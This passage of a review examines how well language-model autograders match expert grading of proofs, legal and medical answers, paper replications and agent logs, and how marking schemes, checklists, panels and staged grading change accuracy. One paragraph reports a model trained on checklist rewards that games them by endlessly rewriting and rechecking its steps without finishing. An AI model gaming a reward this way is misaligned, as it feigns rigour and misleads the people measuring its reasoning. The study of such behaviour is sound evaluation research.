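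### Whether the scheme captures what experts reward

Ma and colleagues tested how much the particular scheme matters by swapping it. They had o3 grade ProofBench with the reference solution and three different sets of marking schemes. The first was the original set, which the experts had used. The second was a fresh set of drafts by the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompt. The third was written by o3. The table adds o3's results with the reference solution alone:

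| Marking scheme | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Kendall's τ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 | +0.48 |
| Original | 0.96 | 76.5% | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| New, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.16 | 70.0% | 0.52 | +0.22 |
| New, by o3 | 1.20 | 70.4% | 0.46 | +0.02 |

The error rose by about a fifth with Gemini's new schemes and by about a quarter with o3's. Both increases are larger than run-to-run variation, since the error had a standard deviation of 0.03 across five runs with the original schemes. The new schemes were still better than none, but they reduced the error by less than half as much as the original ones did.

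The ranking of solutions suffered less than the scores. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in ranking, fell with o3's schemes but rose slightly with Gemini's. With Gemini's schemes, o3 could tell which of two solutions deserved more points as well as before, but its scores matched the experts' less closely.

Ma and colleagues label the original schemes "human", but Gemini had drafted those too. There is little reason to expect a second draft from the same model and prompt to be worse on average. The main difference is that the experts graded with the first draft. The o3 schemes may have been weaker, since the experts had preferred Gemini's drafts in an earlier comparison.

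Two reasonable grading schemes can give the same step different points. A typical olympiad-style scheme might give 1 point to the unfinished polynomial proof that earns 3 under the ProofBench scheme. Even if it misread nothing, an autograder that followed the olympiad-style scheme perfectly would then score every such attempt 2 points lower than the experts did.

A grading scheme may also fail to describe how its users grade. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. In QEDBench, experts often took off 0.5 or more when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip its central derivation, even though their version of the scheme allowed standard graduate-level theorems. An autograder that applied the written rule literally would disagree with them on such proofs.

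### Agreement that comes from shared instructions

When experts and an autograder use the same marking scheme, some of their agreement comes from the scheme and would remain even if the scheme were wrong.

In the earlier IMO-ProofBench problem, positive numbers x, y, z and t satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt, and the task is to prove that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt. Suppose the person writing the marking scheme repeats the mistake in the flawed solution, that xyzt can never exceed 16, and gives 4 points for proving this false bound and 3 points for finishing the proof from there.

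A flawed solution that "proves" the bound gets 7. A correct solution deals separately with products above 16, where

x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ (x + y + z + t)²/4 ≥ (xyzt)²/16 > xyzt

It never proves the bound, so it gets only the 3 points for smaller products.

Suppose a human and an autograder both follow this scheme perfectly on five flawed solutions and five correct ones. As a result, they pass all five flawed solutions and fail all five correct ones. Their grades match exactly, so the correlation and kappa are 1 and the error and bias are 0. Someone who ignored the scheme and judged every solution correctly would disagree with them on all ten verdicts. Against the human's grades, that person's kappa would be −1, the worst possible value.

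Real experts would probably notice such a mistake in a grading scheme, and the QEDBench experts revised their schemes for similar reasons. A more likely problem is that a sound scheme assigns points arbitrarily in places, and both graders follow it.

The swap test gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of grading scheme affects grades. Suppose each grade is the sum of the solution's quality, an adjustment that depends on the scheme, and the grader's own error. If two graders use the same scheme, the adjustment cancels when one grade is subtracted from the other. If they use different but equally good schemes, both adjustments remain, and the average squared difference between the grades rises by 2M, where M is the variance of the adjustments.

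o3's root mean square error rose from 1.27 to 1.47 points when it used Gemini's new schemes. So 2M is about 1.47² − 1.27², or 0.55, which gives the adjustments a standard deviation of about half a point. By this estimate, o3 looked moderately closer to the experts, whose scheme it shared, than it would have to equally good experts who used another scheme. The estimate assumes that the new schemes were no worse than the old ones, which the swap test can't establish.

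Test sets with planted errors don't avoid the circularity, because Ospanov and colleagues chose each error to match a deduction in the marking scheme.

A shared standard is harmless when the grading scheme defines what a grade means, as in a competition or an exam. Graders there are meant to apply the same rules, so an autograder that follows them works as intended. But checking whether a theorem has been proved requires evidence from outside the scheme, such as a counterexample to a particular step or verdicts from experts who have not seen the scheme.

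### Grading without a reference solution

An olympiad marking scheme lists the main steps of known solutions, but for a new theorem, nobody may know yet which steps a proof needs. Ospanov and colleagues point out that reviewers of new theorems have neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, and that writing a good scheme without a reference is an unsolved problem.

Two studies of inexpensive models suggest that a missing reference matters. Naik and colleagues had four open and two frontier models grade three sets of olympiad-level proofs without references. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort. The open models were also less consistent. The share of proofs on which a model gave the same verdict all three times was up to 25 percentage points lower for open models than for frontier models.

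Grayzel gave every grader a reference solution but no marking scheme, and two of the three cheap models matched the frontier models on pass/fail verdicts. The first column below comes from the sample of 200 proofs, and the second can be calculated from Grayzel's other statistics.

| Autograder, with a reference solution | Agreement with human verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 89% |
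| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | 86% |

The third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with the humans on only 79.5% of proofs. GPT-OSS-120B's figures come from the best of its four runs. Its average agreement was 85.1%, still about the same as Opus's.

Grayzel suggests that the reference solution does work the grader would otherwise have to do, but makes no claim about grading without one. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies used different proofs, mostly different models and different pass marks (7 for Naik and colleagues, 6 for Grayzel). A reference solution also gave DeepSeek-R1, a weaker grader, little help on ProofBench. A direct test would have the same cheap and frontier models grade the same proofs with and without a reference solution.

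Naik and colleagues also found a way to close much of the gap without a reference. After searching for prompts that find errors, they searched for a combination of prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts more accurate. The resulting method grades each proof 12 times. Five gradings use the same general prompt, and the other seven each use a specialised one, for example to check whether every step follows or whether the proof applies its theorems correctly. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 gradings accept it.

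On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than either frontier model achieved with a single prompt. These prompts are a kind of grading guideline that can be written without knowing a solution. But the search used human grades of olympiad proofs to choose the prompts and the threshold of 8, and Naik and colleagues did not test the result on new research.

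Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a grader could first outline the expected proof and then use the outline as a reference. But a model that misunderstands the problem would repeat the misunderstanding in both the outline and the verdict. Models are already weak on research-level proofs, as the *LemmaBench* results showed. With a new theorem, there may also be no expert verdict to reveal such mistakes, and error rates measured on olympiad problems may underestimate how often graders err on new theorems.

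## Checklists in medicine, law and research tasks

Outside mathematics, a question rarely has a single correct answer that could serve as a reference. Two doctors can give the same patient sound advice in very different words. Many benchmarks in medicine, law and research therefore use checklists. Experts write yes/no items for each question and assign points to each. The autograder decides which items a response meets, and a program adds up the points.

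To give one overall grade, a grader must notice what a response contains, decide how much each part matters and combine these judgments into a number. With a checklist, the experts decide how much each part matters when they write and weight the items, so the autograder only has to check the response against each item.

Writing a checklist costs more than applying it. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) spent about $154,000 on reference answers and checklists for 872 Chinese legal questions, of which they kept 649. They paid each expert between $44 and $74 per question to write these, but only about $1.50 per question to apply the checklists.

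### A checklist with five items

One LexRubric question concerns a car that secures three debts. B has a registered mortgage on it, C later received it as a pledge, and D repaired it and is keeping it until the owner pays the bill. The correct order of payment is D, B, C. One model gave this order and earned 26 points: 10 for the order, 8 for stating that D's right to keep the car outranks the other claims, and 8 for stating that B's registration came before C's pledge. It earned nothing on three items that required citing specific articles of the Civil Code, because it cited none.

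A simpler, invented checklist for the same question could have five items worth 20 points in total:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Ranks D first, B second and C third | 12 |
| States that D repaired the car and still has it | 2 |
| States that the repair bill is unpaid | 2 |
| States that B registered the mortgage | 2 |
| States that C received the car after that registration | 2 |

Suppose a response states all four facts but ranks C ahead of B, and an expert gives it 8 points. An autograder that misses the ranking error but judges the facts correctly agrees with the expert on 80% of the items, yet it gives 20 points, which is 12 too high. Another autograder catches the ranking error but marks all four facts as missing. It agrees with the expert on only 20% of the items, but its score of 0 is 8 points too low. When the weights are this uneven, item agreement is a poor guide to the error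 in the score.

Suppose a response ranks the creditors correctly and states all four facts, but explains that the smallest debt must always be paid first by law, and that D's debt is the smallest and C's the largest. No such rule exists, and it would give the wrong order for other debts. The response still earns 20 out of 20, even from a perfect autograder, because no item covers the reason for the ranking. The experts could add such an item, but they would have to think of it in advance. LexRubric includes items that deduct points for mistakes its experts expected.

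### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses checklists to grade models' answers in medical conversations. OpenAI tested its autograder on 34 checklist items that apply to many conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the physicians' verdicts from this test. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response judged on one item. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

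OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used as the grader, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of cases that both the model and the physicians mark as met, divided by the number the model marks as met plus the number the physicians do. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way. A program that marked every case as met would have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

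GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other; both figures ranged from 55% to 75%. The physicians' agreement is a low standard, and better-trained physicians might not raise it much. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between items accounted for 15.8%, and the rest was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but not when the medical question had no settled answer. Even so, missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

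When graders disagree on checklist items, their total scores differ too. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. The study also tested newer autograders on 52 of the original English cases. Their F1 against the original physicians was about 0.67, compared with 0.728 between the physicians themselves.

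Changing the autograder can also shift the scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1 to grade OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. With this grader, gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points out of 100 higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the hard subset. Gemma was more lenient on items written for a single conversation but stricter on the 34 general items, so subtracting a constant would not make the two sets of scores comparable.

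### Replicating research papers

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, had AI agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers without access to the original code. They wrote the 8,316 checklist items with the papers' authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each item had to be specific enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

The items form a tree. Each group's score is the weighted average of the scores in it, and group scores are averaged in the same way up to the total. If an item has a quarter of the weight in its group, and the group has half of the total weight, the item is worth an eighth of the total. A group of several hundred items can therefore count for no more than a neighbouring group of three.

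Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand to test autograders. OpenAI's o3-mini matched their verdicts with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Grading one replication with o3-mini cost about $66, while an expert would need tens of hours. They call the model a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert. They treated the human verdicts as correct, so the test doesn't show how often a second expert would have agreed.

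Accuracy depended on the kind of item:

| What the item checks | F1 of o3-mini as autograder | Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as agent |
|---|---|---|
| The code contains a correct implementation | 0.72 | 35.4% |
| The code ran | 0.82 | 1.8% |
| The results match the paper's | 0.94 | 0.7% |

Comparing a recorded result with the paper's claim is easier than working out from source code whether a method is right. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned nearly all its points on code items, where the autograder was least accurate. It reproduced almost none of the results, even though its overall score was 21.0%.

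### Legal answers, software designs and agents' work

For LexRubric, three legal experts applied the checklists to six models' answers to 50 questions. The autograder, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.4% of items (kappa 0.59). This compares well with the wide disagreement between human reviewers in BenGER and the human-rights-law study, although the tasks and measures differ.

Chen and colleagues also compared rankings of the models. Qwen3.6-27B's ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.80 with the experts' ranking and 0.97 to 0.99 with those of three other autograders. This gap may overstate how much more autograders agree with each other than with experts, because the experts ranked only six models, while the autograders ranked 18, including four with scores below 18% that any grader would put at the bottom.

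In *SLR-EVAL* (2026), AI agents review proposals for changes to large software projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. The checklist for each proposal lists problems that the project's experts raised in their public review, and the changes they agreed on. For example, one proposal concerned jobs that need several processors at once. The experts noticed that two jobs could each hold half of the processors and wait forever for the rest. An autograder only has to decide whether the agent's review identifies the same problem, rather than find it independently.

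Two people independently checked 852 items. They agreed with each other on 89.6% (kappa 0.75), and a single model verdict agreed with a person's on 89.9% (kappa 0.74). On this task, the model was as good as a second human at recognising points that experts had already made.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested autograders on much longer material. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items about research reports and about logs of coding agents' work. Two groups of annotators judged every item and agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the disagreements. The table shows balanced accuracy against the final verdicts:

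| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |

The best models scored close to the annotators, who had an advantage because the final verdicts were based on the annotators' own verdicts. All the graders in the table did worse on the coding logs, which are about seven times as long as the reports and where the relevant evidence is spread over many steps.

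Peng and colleagues found two common types of error: accepting partial evidence as enough, and adding a requirement that the item did not contain. In one case, a user asked an agent to paste a secret key. The agent refused and cited a hidden rule that it was supposed to keep to itself. The item was about whether the agent had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The autograder marked it as met because the agent had protected the key, even though the agent had revealed the rule.

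### Checklists compared with overall grades

A grader who gives an essay one overall score has to decide how much each of its qualities counts. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found only weak agreement between human scores and those of GPT and Llama models without special training. The models gave short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did.

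Other studies also found that models avoid the ends of the scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. Some narrowing is normal when graders disagree, because an essay with an extreme score from one reader will often get a more moderate score from another. The University of Cambridge (2026) reported that three leading systems placed more than 750 psychology essays in the same broad grade band as the examiners only 35% to 65% of the time. The systems also undervalued the best work and overvalued the weakest.

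Models agree more closely with human graders when they check an essay for particular content than when they give it an overall score. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gave a model a list of valid arguments and had it report which ones each essay contained. The model agreed with a researcher on 94.7% of these verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.76. Models in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reached a weighted kappa of about 0.6 on overall scores. The two papers used different essays, models and types of kappa, so the comparison is only suggestive.

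Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested different methods on the same material for the research organisation RAND. Two of their test sets were answers to specialised biology questions, each with its own list of criteria, and logs of agents trying to order DNA online. The autograders either gave a score in a single step or judged one item at a time. The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale:

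| Autograder | Biology, one step | Biology, item by item | DNA orders, one step | DNA orders, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On the biology answers, grading item by item helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain. On the DNA orders, grading item by item made every model less accurate. Judging the criteria separately is therefore not always worth the extra work. The criteria themselves may still be useful, because the autograders also had the experts' criteria when they graded in one step.

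Peng and colleagues found the opposite for coding logs, where every model they tested became less accurate when it had to judge four or five items at once. They measured verdicts on individual items, whereas Dev and colleagues measured total scores, in which errors on different items can cancel. The RAND study also used only older models that don't reason at length before answering.

For essays, Dev and colleagues split the general scale into two criteria with three parts each. This raised the error of all five models, for example from 11.9% to 15.5% for GPT-4o. Each part still required a judgement of quality, so the models made several subjective decisions instead of one.

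The RAND study also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Grading in one step, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 13.4% on the essays, compared with 15.9% for three administrative assistants. On the biology answers, its error was 12.0%, compared with 18.7% for three research assistants. After allowing for differences between individual graders, its advantage was statistically significant only for the essays. The comparison is weak evidence that a model can replace a trained grader, because it had only three people per task and included no experts. The study's main result, that one-step grading had an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower, comes from a comparison with weaker autograders, not with people.

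### What checklists make easier and what they leave out

Checklists are most useful for questions that a grader can settle by pointing to a passage, such as whether an answer gives a certain warning, reports the right number or mentions a known flaw. Questions about how the parts of an answer fit together are harder. On RuVerBench's research reports, GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic, and nearly every other model was also weaker on logic. Peng and colleagues had removed items that depended on personal preference, combined several conditions or lacked the necessary evidence, so checklists written with less care would probably produce more errors.

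A checklist can also miss good ideas that its writers did not have. In SLR-Eval, an agent that finds a real flaw the human reviewers overlooked earns no marks for it. The benchmark doesn't penalise such points either, because the autograder can't reliably check whether they are valid. An agent does lose marks for contradicting the experts' conclusions, even though the experts could be wrong.

The choice and weighting of items can determine which response scores higher. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three readers score Korean essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. Essays by language models outscored students' essays by 18.35 points on average, and 44.7% of that lead came from two criteria, spelling and a suitable style for the genre. The students did at least as well as any of the models on both creativity criteria, but the readers agreed poorly on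 those. Dropping such criteria would make the grading look more reliable and increase the models' lead.

Models can also learn to meet checklist items without reasoning any better. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, examined a model trained to maximise its total checklist score on mathematics problems. Some items rewarded visible self-checking, and the model kept rewriting and rechecking its steps in 48.1% of its attempts at a 2025 competition, often without finishing. When the researchers attached each item to the step it judged and rewarded the steps separately, that share fell to 26.5%. The share of attempts with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

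## Repeated gradings, panels and multi-step grading

Most of the results so far come from grading each solution once, with one model. An autograder may grade the same solution differently on another run, so some of its errors are random, and averaging several gradings reduces them. Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every run or in every model on a panel.

### Random and shared errors

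Suppose two autograders each make errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

2 × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two graders each have a typical error of 2 points and their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the typical error of their average is 1.41 points. If ρ is 0.9, it is 1.95, so the second grader barely reduces the error. Even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would leave an error of 2 × √0.9, or 1.90 points. Averaging doesn't remove shared bias either. If both graders' scores are 1 point too high on average, the mean of their scores will be too.

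The same reasoning gives the number of independent graders that a panel of k graders is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models like these could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same developer.

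This task is much shorter than grading a proof, and the correct answer was just the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

### Repeating one grader

Ma and colleagues ran o3 on ProofBench five times. Averaging the five runs reduced the root mean square error from 1.265 points for a single run to 1.169 and raised Kendall's τ from 0.51 to 0.58. The bias was 0.02 points in both cases.

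These figures give a rough estimate of how much of o3's error was random. Let s² be the part of the squared error that recurs in every run and v the part that varies between runs. Then s² + v = 1.265² and s² + v/5 = 1.169², which gives v = 0.29 and s² = 1.31. Less than a fifth of a single run's squared error was random, and averaging unlimited runs would still leave an error of about 1.14 points. Some of the recurring part may come from the experts' mistakes.

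Averaging repeated gradings helps more when a grader is inconsistent. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* checked its graders against 90 human-graded proofs. A single grading by Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, a small open model, correlated with the human grades at 0.56, and the average of five gradings correlated at 0.73. This increase implies that two Nemotron gradings of the same proofs correlate with each other at only about 0.5.

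Averaging Nemotron's five-run mean with one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.80, compared with 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. With only 90 proofs, that difference could be due to chance.

The same project also had a grading error that repetition could not fix. Some attempts contained no mathematics, only the prompt copied out for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave such attempts 7 points on all five runs and described them as complete proofs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 0. Averaging Nemotron's 7 with two zeros would still give such an attempt more than 2 points.

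The researchers therefore added a rule. If Nemotron gives the highest of the three grades and the grades are at least 4 points apart, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's grade counts. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 attempts. On the 90 human-graded proofs, which included no empty attempts, the rule lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.77.

Ospanov and colleagues had four models grade their proofs with planted errors 16 times each, then took the majority vote of each model's grades. Voting changed each model's bias by less than 0.1 points. It reduced the root mean square error by 0.15 to 0.33 points for three models and left it the same for Gemini 3 Pro. They had used a setting that makes a model's runs very similar, so there was little random error to remove.

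For pass/fail verdicts, the rule for combining runs matters as well as their number. Grayzel ran three inexpensive models three times each on 200 proofs and compared the verdicts with those of human graders:

| Model | Agreement, average single run | Majority of three runs | Pass only if all three runs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.8% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
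| Gemma-4-31B | 81.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |

The majority vote, which mainly removes random error, helped by about a point or less. Requiring all three runs to pass a proof helped GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma much more, because both models passed too many proofs and this rule is stricter. Unlike averaging, the rule changes a grader's bias, so it would make an overly strict grader even stricter.

Varying the prompt can make a single model's errors less alike, as in the 12-grading method from Naik and colleagues described earlier. With this method, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times on 92.0% of ProofBench proofs, up from 76.8%. The method also lowered both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, which a change in strictness alone could not do.

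### A panel of three inexpensive models

Grayzel also combined the three models into a panel, choosing them partly because some tended to grade too high and another too low. On a trial sample, Gemma's grades were on average 0.55 points too high, GPT-OSS's 0.17 too high and DeepSeek's 0.79 too low. The panel then graded all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted proofs that humans had also passed. Recall is the share of human-passed proofs that the grader accepted.

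| Grader | Agreement with human verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.716 | 0.889 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.640 | 0.953 |
| Majority vote | 86.3% | 0.744 | 0.912 |
| All three must pass | 87.9% | 0.855 | 0.777 |

Under the unanimous rule, about one accepted proof in seven was flawed, compared with one in four under the majority vote. But the unanimous rule rejected 22% of the good proofs, while the majority vote rejected 9%. The two rules agreed with the human verdicts about equally often, so the choice between them depends on which error does more harm.

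Under the unanimous rule, dropping Gemma would have changed the verdict on only one of the 1,000 proofs, because Gemma accepted nearly every proof that both other models accepted.

The three models also shared many errors. Based on the figures in the table, DeepSeek accepted 63 of the 659 proofs that humans had failed, GPT-OSS accepted 120 and Gemma accepted 183. If these errors had been independent, all three models would have accepted the same flawed proof about three times, but they did so 45 times. The restricted grading scale may explain the 32 of these that were near misses, but the other 13 are still four times the number expected among all 659.

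#### Cost and the best single member

Grayzel compared the panel with two frontier models on the sample of 200 proofs, at May 2026 prices:

| Grader | Agreement with human verdict | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| Majority vote of three models | 85.5% | $1.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | $28.61 |
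| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |

The panel matched Opus on agreement at about a nineteenth of the cost. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 points in Opus's favour to 3.5 points in the panel's.

The majority vote did not beat its best member. On this sample, GPT-OSS-120B alone agreed with the human graders more often than the vote did, and it cost less than a fifth as much. On the full benchmark, DeepSeek scored one point higher than the vote. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) likewise found that combining different proof judges did no better than using the best single judge.

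But it is hard to know in advance which member will be best. It was GPT-OSS on the sample of 200, DeepSeek on the full benchmark and Gemma on ProofBench. On ProofBench, the majority vote narrowly beat all three, with 91.3% agreement compared with 90.3% for Gemma. Someone who picked DeepSeek because of its results on IMO-GradingBench would have had the weakest of the three on ProofBench. A majority vote protects against a bad choice of model, though it rarely improves on the best one.

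### Writing a marking scheme before grading

Multi-step grading divides the work into separate tasks instead of repeating the same one. *RefGrader* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and starts from a collection of known solutions to each problem, taken from an online forum:

1. The model groups the known solutions by approach.
2. It finds the group most similar to the candidate solution.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into main ideas and smaller steps.
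4. It divides 7 points among the main ideas and writes rules for partial credit.
5. It looks for errors in the candidate solution, including contradictions with the reference solution, and grades it with the new scheme.

Only the matching and the final grading depend on the candidate solution, so the other steps need to run only once per problem. The matching also helps fit the scheme to the solution's approach.

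The researchers tested this on model-written solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, after removing most of the solutions with a grade of 0:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no reference solution | 2.32 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Matched reference solution, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

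Most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. The matched reference solution alone reduced the error by only 0.05 points. On ProofBench, a scheme also helped much more than a reference solution, so the gain may be due more to having a scheme than to grading in several steps.

The five-step method helped mainly by reducing bias. The one-step grader almost never gave a grade below 3, even to worthless solutions, while the five-step version gave many of them low grades. Weighted kappa rose by 0.31, but the correlation, which bias does not affect, rose by only 0.07. Part of the one-step grader's bias may have come from its prompt, whose general scale gave 3 points for "partial progress" and 4 for "substantial progress".

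The five-step method changed the order of the steps and also used more computation. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, the researchers averaged repeated gradings by each method. This did not consistently improve the grading, except for one version that gave more points to ideas that are harder to think of. Averaging across four different versions helped more. On a separate set of 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems, it lowered the root mean square error to 1.52 points, from 1.75 for the best single version.

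### Grading in stages

Ma and colleagues tried two staged methods on ProofBench. In the two-step method, the autograder first decides whether the proof is correct and lists the main errors, then uses this to give a grade from 0 to 7. The table compares it with ordinary grading, with bias in brackets after each mean absolute error:

| Autograder | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.07 (−0.10) |
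| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.25 (+0.32) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 (+0.73) | 1.30 (+0.53) |

The two-step method lowered the grades of all three models. That helped o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which had graded too generously, but not o3, which had almost no bias to correct. Strict instructions had a similar effect. The two-step method did not reliably improve the ranking of solutions, since Kendall's τ rose slightly for o4-mini but fell for o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

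In the other method, the autograder grades the proof, criticises its own grading and then gives a final verdict. The criticism reduced o3's grading error slightly, from 1.11 to 1.06 points, but the final verdict did not reduce it further and made o3 too strict by 0.23 points. For o4-mini, both the grading error and the bias were slightly larger in the final verdict than in the first grading. A model that has missed a mistake in the proof may miss it again when it reviews its own grading.

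Dividing up the proof itself looks more promising for finding errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares three ways of using GPT-OSS-120B to check proofs. One is OSVerify, which breaks a proof down and has a second component, the validator, vote on the result. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones:

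| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

The single judgement scored zero because it rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, which is over the limit. A yes-or-no verdict can't be made more lenient, so the only permitted rule was to pass every proof. The zeros therefore don't show that a single judgement never finds an error. With 16 votes, the user can choose how many are needed to reject a proof, and part of the gain from voting comes from this control over strictness. The test sets are also small. The First Proof set has 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection.

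### Arguing for every possible grade

Ospanov and colleagues designed a grader that considers every grade from 0 to 7 before choosing one. The model first writes an argument for each grade. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these grades is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that is converted to 0 to 1. After rating every grade once, it repeatedly chooses which one to examine again. The method borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to try next. At round t, the model picks the grade with the highest value of

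average rating + 0.25 × √(2 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times it has already rated that grade. The second term favours grades it has examined less often. For example, in round 10, a grade with two ratings that average 0.625 has a value of 1.00. A grade with a single rating of 0.5 has a value of 1.04, so the model would examine it first. The tests used 16 rounds.

The next table compares this bandit grader with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings. Scatter is the root mean square error that remains after removing the bias, √(error² − bias²).

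| Model | Bias, vote | Bias, bandit | Scatter, vote | Scatter, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −0.60 | 2.04 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +0.34 | 2.08 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | −0.98 | 2.44 | 1.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 | +0.20 | 2.16 | 2.64 |

The bandit grader greatly reduced the bias of the three generous models, although it made Qwen too strict. It also reduced Qwen's scatter but increased Kimi's. A plausible explanation is that writing an argument for a low grade makes a generous model look for faults it would otherwise miss.

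However, low bias on this test does not by itself show better judgement. The 48 solutions were built to match randomly drawn target grades, so a grader that picked grades at random would probably have little bias too. Kimi's results are partly consistent with this, since its bias almost disappeared but its weighted kappa reached only 0.35. The evidence of better judgement is stronger for Gemini, whose weighted kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and for Qwen, whose kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.57. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot be used for most new theorems.

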